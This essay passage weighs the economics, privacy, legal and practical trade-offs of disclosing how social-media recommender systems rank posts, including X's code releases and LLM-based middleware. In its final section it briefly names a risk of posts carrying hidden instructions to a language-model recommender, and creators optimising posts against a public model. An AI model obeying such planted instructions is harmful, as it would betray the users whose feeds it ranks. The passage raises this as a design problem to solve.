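Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the risk of manipulation is not in principle a reason for secrecy, because platforms can detect manipulation and make their systems more resistant to it. But this takes skilled staff, and he notes that Twitter had let many of its engineers go.

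### When secrecy helps

Some economists have argued for a narrower kind of secrecy. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer model a worker who has two tasks and knows which is easier. If the worker also knows exactly how much each task counts towards their pay, they may neglect one. If the employer keeps those weights secret, a cautious worker will do some of both.

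Suppose a creator on a platform has ten hours to divide between making a video accurate and making it entertaining, and the video's value to viewers is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. If the creator knows that only entertainment counts, they spend all ten hours on it, and the value is 10 × 0 = 0. If they know that one of the two will count but not which, they might split their time evenly, which gives 5 × 5 = 25.

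The worker in this model still knows that both tasks matter, so the model supports hiding the weights but not the factors themselves. Hiding the weights also makes pay uncertain, which is a burden on creators who depend on it, while the platform gets the benefit.

### When disclosure raises quality

Disclosure can also improve what people make. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models an employer who wants to hire talented workers and can observe two features. One, such as education, makes workers more productive and is easier for talented workers to acquire. The other is only a cue to talent. Workers don't know what the cue is while the algorithm is secret, but once the employer discloses it, anyone can copy the cue with almost no effort.

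The employer can gain by revealing the cue it uses to identify talented workers. While the cue is secret, these workers have little reason to invest in education. Once it is revealed and everyone copies it, talented workers need another way to stand out, so education becomes worth investing in.

The same effect could occur on a video platform. Suppose 100 skilled and 100 unskilled creators compete for 100 promoted places, each worth 50. Before disclosure, the platform promotes videos with the cue, which 80 skilled and 20 unskilled creators happen to use, and nobody pays for research. After disclosure, everyone uses the cue, so the platform promotes well-researched videos instead. The table shows the results if research costs skilled creators 30 and unskilled creators 60, and if it costs them 5 and 10.

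| | Secret cue | Disclosed, expensive research | Disclosed, cheap research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted videos by skilled creators | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| Promoted videos that are well researched | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average gain of a skilled creator | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Average gain of an unskilled creator | 10 | 0 | 15 |

If research is expensive, only skilled creators invest in it. Viewers get better videos, but both groups of creators are worse off. If research is cheap, all 200 creators invest and half of them get a place. The platform can no longer tell skilled creators from the others, so viewers gain only if research improves a video by more than the lost skill would have.

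Wang and colleagues likewise found that workers usually prefer secrecy when the employer prefers disclosure, and vice versa. In some cases both prefer disclosure, but the employer in their model can hire everyone who qualifies, whereas a feed has limited space.

These results assume that the platform can measure something viewers value and wants to reward it. If it can measure only cues that creators can produce with little effort, disclosure lowers quality, as with the chapter headings. If it mainly wants viewing time, disclosure will encourage creators to make whatever is hardest to stop watching.

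### Users' privacy

Privacy is a good reason not to publish individual viewing histories. It can also be a reason not to publish trained models, which may retain traces of their training data. Even totals can reveal something about a person. If a platform reports that one person in a village watched a video about leaving an abusive partner, the neighbours may guess who it was.

A platform can reduce this risk by omitting small groups or adding a random number to each total. An error of 1,000 would hide a group of 200 and change a total of 5 million by only 0.02%. But it would change a total of 4,000 by 25%, so the totals would be least accurate for the rare, concentrated exposure that regulators worry about.

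In 2020 Facebook showed that a platform can release data on a large scale while protecting privacy. It gave approved researchers totals for how people had viewed and shared about 38 million web links, with random errors added to protect users. The following year Facebook admitted that it had mistakenly left about half of its US users out of the data. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the data did not match Facebook's public report on its most widely viewed posts. The public figures exposed the error even though they were much less detailed.

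### Trade secrets and bargaining

Companies spend a lot of money developing recommender systems, and would have less reason to if rivals could copy them. In *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act*, Budzinski and Karg (2022) add that forcing platforms to publish their algorithms would weaken the competition to build the best one.

The argument is strongest for new techniques, but Narayanan points out that recommender systems built to increase engagement follow a well-known template. X has released ranking code under a licence that lets anyone, including rivals, reuse it. This suggests that X values its users and their data more than its code, though a company with a better system might decide differently.

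Platforms have a weaker case for secrecy over records of what they showed people. EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it has commercial value because it is secret. A rival couldn't build a recommender system from the number of people who saw a news report. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected most of X's secrecy claims in Danny Mekić's case.

Some information is valuable mainly in negotiations. Suppose a publisher's videos earn a platform 300 a month, and the publisher asks for half of what it believes they earn. A publisher that believes they earn 100 asks for 50, but it would ask for 150 if it knew the true figure. Disclosure would transfer 100 a month from the platform to the publisher.

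That explains why a platform would resist disclosure, but it isn't a good reason for the law to help it do so. AI Futures' *A Policy for More Transparent Recommender Systems* accepts that disclosure may reduce profits when customers learn what a system is designed to do, and regards this as correcting a market failure. Netflix has published a lot about its audiences in its viewing reports and stayed in business. Disclosing detailed prices needs more care, because competing platforms could use them to avoid undercutting each other.

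### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. But under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision about a lawyer's advertisements, a state can require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement isn't unduly burdensome.

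A California law of 2022 went further by requiring large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how their rules defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and on how they enforced those rules. X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court held that these requirements were probably unconstitutional because they would make a company express a view on what counts as hate speech or disinformation, not just disclose facts. California settled in February 2025 and gave up those parts of the law, but companies still have to publish their terms of service.

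Three weeks earlier, the same court had blocked a different California requirement, which would have made companies report on the risk that their services exposed children to harmful material. The DSA requires similar reports in Europe. In December 2024, a federal judge also blocked a rule that would have made platforms publish how many of their users were minors. The number is a plain fact, but the judge saw no reason why publishing it would reduce the harm to children.

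These decisions don't rule out all mandatory disclosure. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to include and how to arrange them as expression, but it left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Courts would probably be more likely to uphold a duty to report how many people saw each of the thousand most widely shown posts than a duty to explain why the platform promoted them. The state would still have to show what purpose the figures served.

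### What X's code releases revealed

X has published its ranking code several times, so outsiders have been able to test how much they can learn from it. The first release was on 31 March 2023, when the company was still called Twitter. Elon Musk presented it partly as a way to settle suspicions about shadow bans, according to Fortune (2023).

The code Twitter published showed how to train its ranking models but didn't include the models or the data, which Narayanan says Twitter could not have released without violating users' privacy. Outsiders therefore couldn't run the system to see why it had recommended a particular post. Twitter also left out most of the code for detecting posts that break its rules, in case it helped people evade detection. Platforms often use such detectors to decide which posts to demote. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called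 the release highly redacted but saw no sign that the published parts were fake.

The most useful disclosure was the list of weights, which Twitter published separately because it changed them often. A reply that drew a response from the original author counted as much as 75 retweets. The list also suggested that the system didn't favour posts that users lingered on, and that it heavily penalised posts a user was likely to reject. Narayanan thought both were good for users.

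Even a published weight doesn't show how many more people will see a post. The 2023 code multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two or four, but Narayanan warns that their reach may have grown by more or less than that. For example, if a feed shows only posts that score above 10, doubling a post's score gets it into the feed if it started at 6 but not if it started at 3.

On 20 January 2026, X released the code for a new system, in which a model based on its chatbot, Grok, predicts how each user will respond. Unlike in 2023, X withheld the weights, "for security reasons". Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that any political bias is now in the trained model, where nobody can find it by reading the code.

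Data matter so much because the same ranking code can produce very different feeds. Suppose two platforms both give a like 1 point and a reply 10, and users on both like 5% of all posts. On the first, they reply to 1% of news reports and 3% of insults, so a news report scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 and an insult scores 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. On the second, they reply to 3% of news reports and 1% of insults, so the scores are reversed. The first platform's feed would be full of insults and the second's full of news.

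Musk had promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). That schedule would have meant five releases by mid-May, but X had made only three sets of changes to its public repository. The May update did let people run the whole sequence from finding posts to ranking them.

The release of 13 August included the weights and filters and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also introduced a page where people who had posted at least ten times in the past month could download a file showing any labels on their account or posts, similar to the information Mekić had to go to court for. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, reports that X said it wanted people to be able to find out for themselves "whether a platform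 is limiting their reach".

Publishing code doesn't prove that a company uses it. In July Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check that X's live system matched its published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Reviewers could rerun a sample of past feed requests through the published code, with the same model and data, and compare the results with what users saw. This would work only if X had saved everything the system used at the time and the sample was large. If a secret rule affected one request in 1,000, a random sample of 500 would miss it 61% of the time, and a sample of 5,000 less than 1% of the time.

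### Matching the disclosure to the recipient

Code, parameters, exposure totals and individual records answer different questions and carry different risks.

| Release | What outsiders can learn | What remains hidden | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The stages of ranking and the kinds of rule | What the model learned, and who saw what | People evade the filters |
| Parameters, such as weights and goals | Which behaviour the platform rewards | The predictions for each user | People fake cheap cues |
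| Exposure totals | How many people saw an item or subject | Who they were, and why they saw it | Small groups become identifiable |
| Individual records | How concentrated the exposure was, and on whom | The platform's motives, and often the model's reasons | Private lives become public |

Narayanan considers the signals a system uses and its definition of engagement an essential part of transparency, and points out that a platform can publish them without publishing its code. Exposure totals are more useful than the code or these details to someone who wants to know what a feed does to its users. X's releases contain thousands of lines of code but no figures on who saw what.

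No single release of information suits everyone, because the people who need the most detail are not always those who could misuse it. The second table shows a possible way to divide the information among them, taking the objections above into account.

| Recipient | What it should receive | What it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The system's goals and main signals, advertising archives, and rounded exposure totals for widely shown items and sensitive subjects | Cheap cues and individual records |
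| Producers | Reach of their own items, reasons for any restriction, and notice of major ranking changes | Rivals' figures and viewers' identities |
| Auditors | The live code, models, weights and logs, on the platform's own systems | Permission to publish them |
| Researchers | Individual records without names, and the results of experiments, on a secure system | Names and contact details |
| Regulators | Everything above, and internal documents about why the company made its choices | Viewers' names, in most cases |

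Confidential disclosure removes most of the risk of manipulation, but the public has to trust whoever receives the information. US television ratings have the same weakness, since only a few people are allowed to read the audit reports. Publishing totals helps because anyone can compare them with a regulator's or auditor's conclusions, as Giglietto did with Facebook's data.

AI Futures proposes that platforms tell an independent public authority which types of algorithm they use, what goals they set for them and what data they train them on. It answers the objection that recommender systems are too complex to explain by arguing that people choose the goals and the data.

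Söderlund, Engström and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regulating high-reach AI* that individual users can't observe a recommender system's large-scale effects. They therefore consider measures such as the DSA's risk assessments more important than explanations for users, and stress that the result will depend on the bodies that oversee the platforms.

### Does disclosure change anything?

Budzinski and Karg predicted that the DSA's transparency rules might prove a "paper tiger". They argue that most people look at only the first four or five results and stop when they find something good enough. People would notice a ranking slowly getting worse only if they regularly compared several services, which few will do just to choose a video. Even those who notice may stay, because leaving means losing their contacts and starting again elsewhere.

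Suppose reading the explanations and comparing two services takes time worth €10, and has a one in 20 chance of leading someone to a service worth €50 more to them. The expected benefit is €2.50, which is less than the value of the time, so it makes sense not to bother.

The same calculation gives a different result for someone acting for many people. If a consumer group spends €100,000 on an investigation with a one in 20 chance of winning a change worth €1 to each of 10 million users, the expected benefit is €500,000. AI Futures draws a parallel with food labels, which many people ignore but which still help people with allergies and let journalists and health authorities compare products.

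Budzinski and Karg, writing in 2022 before anyone had enforced the DSA, are probably right that explanations alone will change few people's choice of platform, but platforms have since changed for other reasons. Bits of Freedom's lawsuit forced Meta to redesign its feed settings, and the Commission's fine led X to promise researchers better access. In both cases, an organisation that could demand a change or sue for one had used the information. Budzinski and Karg themselves considered data access for vetted researchers an improvement.

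They also doubt that transparency can prevent political bias in news rankings, and suggest requiring platforms to consider the quality of a source. This would directly affect what people see, but someone would have to define quality, and governments could abuse that power.

### Letting users choose another recommender

Another approach is to let people choose who ranks their feed. In 2020 Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed "middleware", software from another company, chosen by the user, that would filter and order the platform's posts. One company might favour local news, and another might filter out insults. Users could then replace a bad recommender while staying on the same platform as their friends.

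A proposed amendment to the DSA would have required very large platforms to offer this choice, but the final law did not include it. The Digital Markets Act makes the most powerful platforms open some of their technology to other companies' services, but it is uncertain whether that covers recommender systems. The social network Bluesky already lets users pick feeds that other people have built.

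Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) write in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* that the idea has largely stalled elsewhere. Conventional recommender systems need records of many people's behaviour, and platforms refuse to share these, citing competition and data protection law. The data protection reason has substance, because a user can agree to hand over their own history, but not the histories of similar users or the private posts of friends. Cambridge Analytica obtained much of its data through people who agreed to share their own information and unknowingly exposed their friends'.

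Lazar and colleagues suggest using language models instead. A user might write "more local news, fewer arguments about celebrities", and the model would judge how well each post fits. This would need far less behavioural data, and the user could read and correct the description of their interests. They list four remaining problems: finding suitable posts without a platform's central records, keeping computing costs down, accurately representing what people want, and preventing posts from containing hidden instructions to the model. The last is a new form of the manipulation problem. If the model is public, a creator could test thousands of versions of a post on it and publish the highest-scoring one.

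The cost depends on how many posts the model has to process. Suppose a user opens the feed ten times a day, each request has 1,700 candidates, as on X, and each post is 500 tokens long (tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes). That makes 8.5 million tokens a day, which at $0.10 per million would cost about $25 a month. If a cheaper filter first cut the candidates to 100, the cost would fall to $1.50. Paying for this with advertising would give the new recommender some of the same incentives as the old one, while charging for subscriptions would leave people who can't afford them with the platform's default feed.

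A choice of recommenders would also make it harder to learn what a whole population sees. At present a platform has the log, and a regulator can demand it. If 50 companies ranked people's feeds, the reasons for their rankings would be spread across 50 sets of records, many held by companies too small for the DSA's strictest rules. If the recommender ran on a person's own phone and collected posts from all over the internet, there might be no central record. This would protect users' privacy, but anyone who wanted to measure exposure would have to rely on volunteers.
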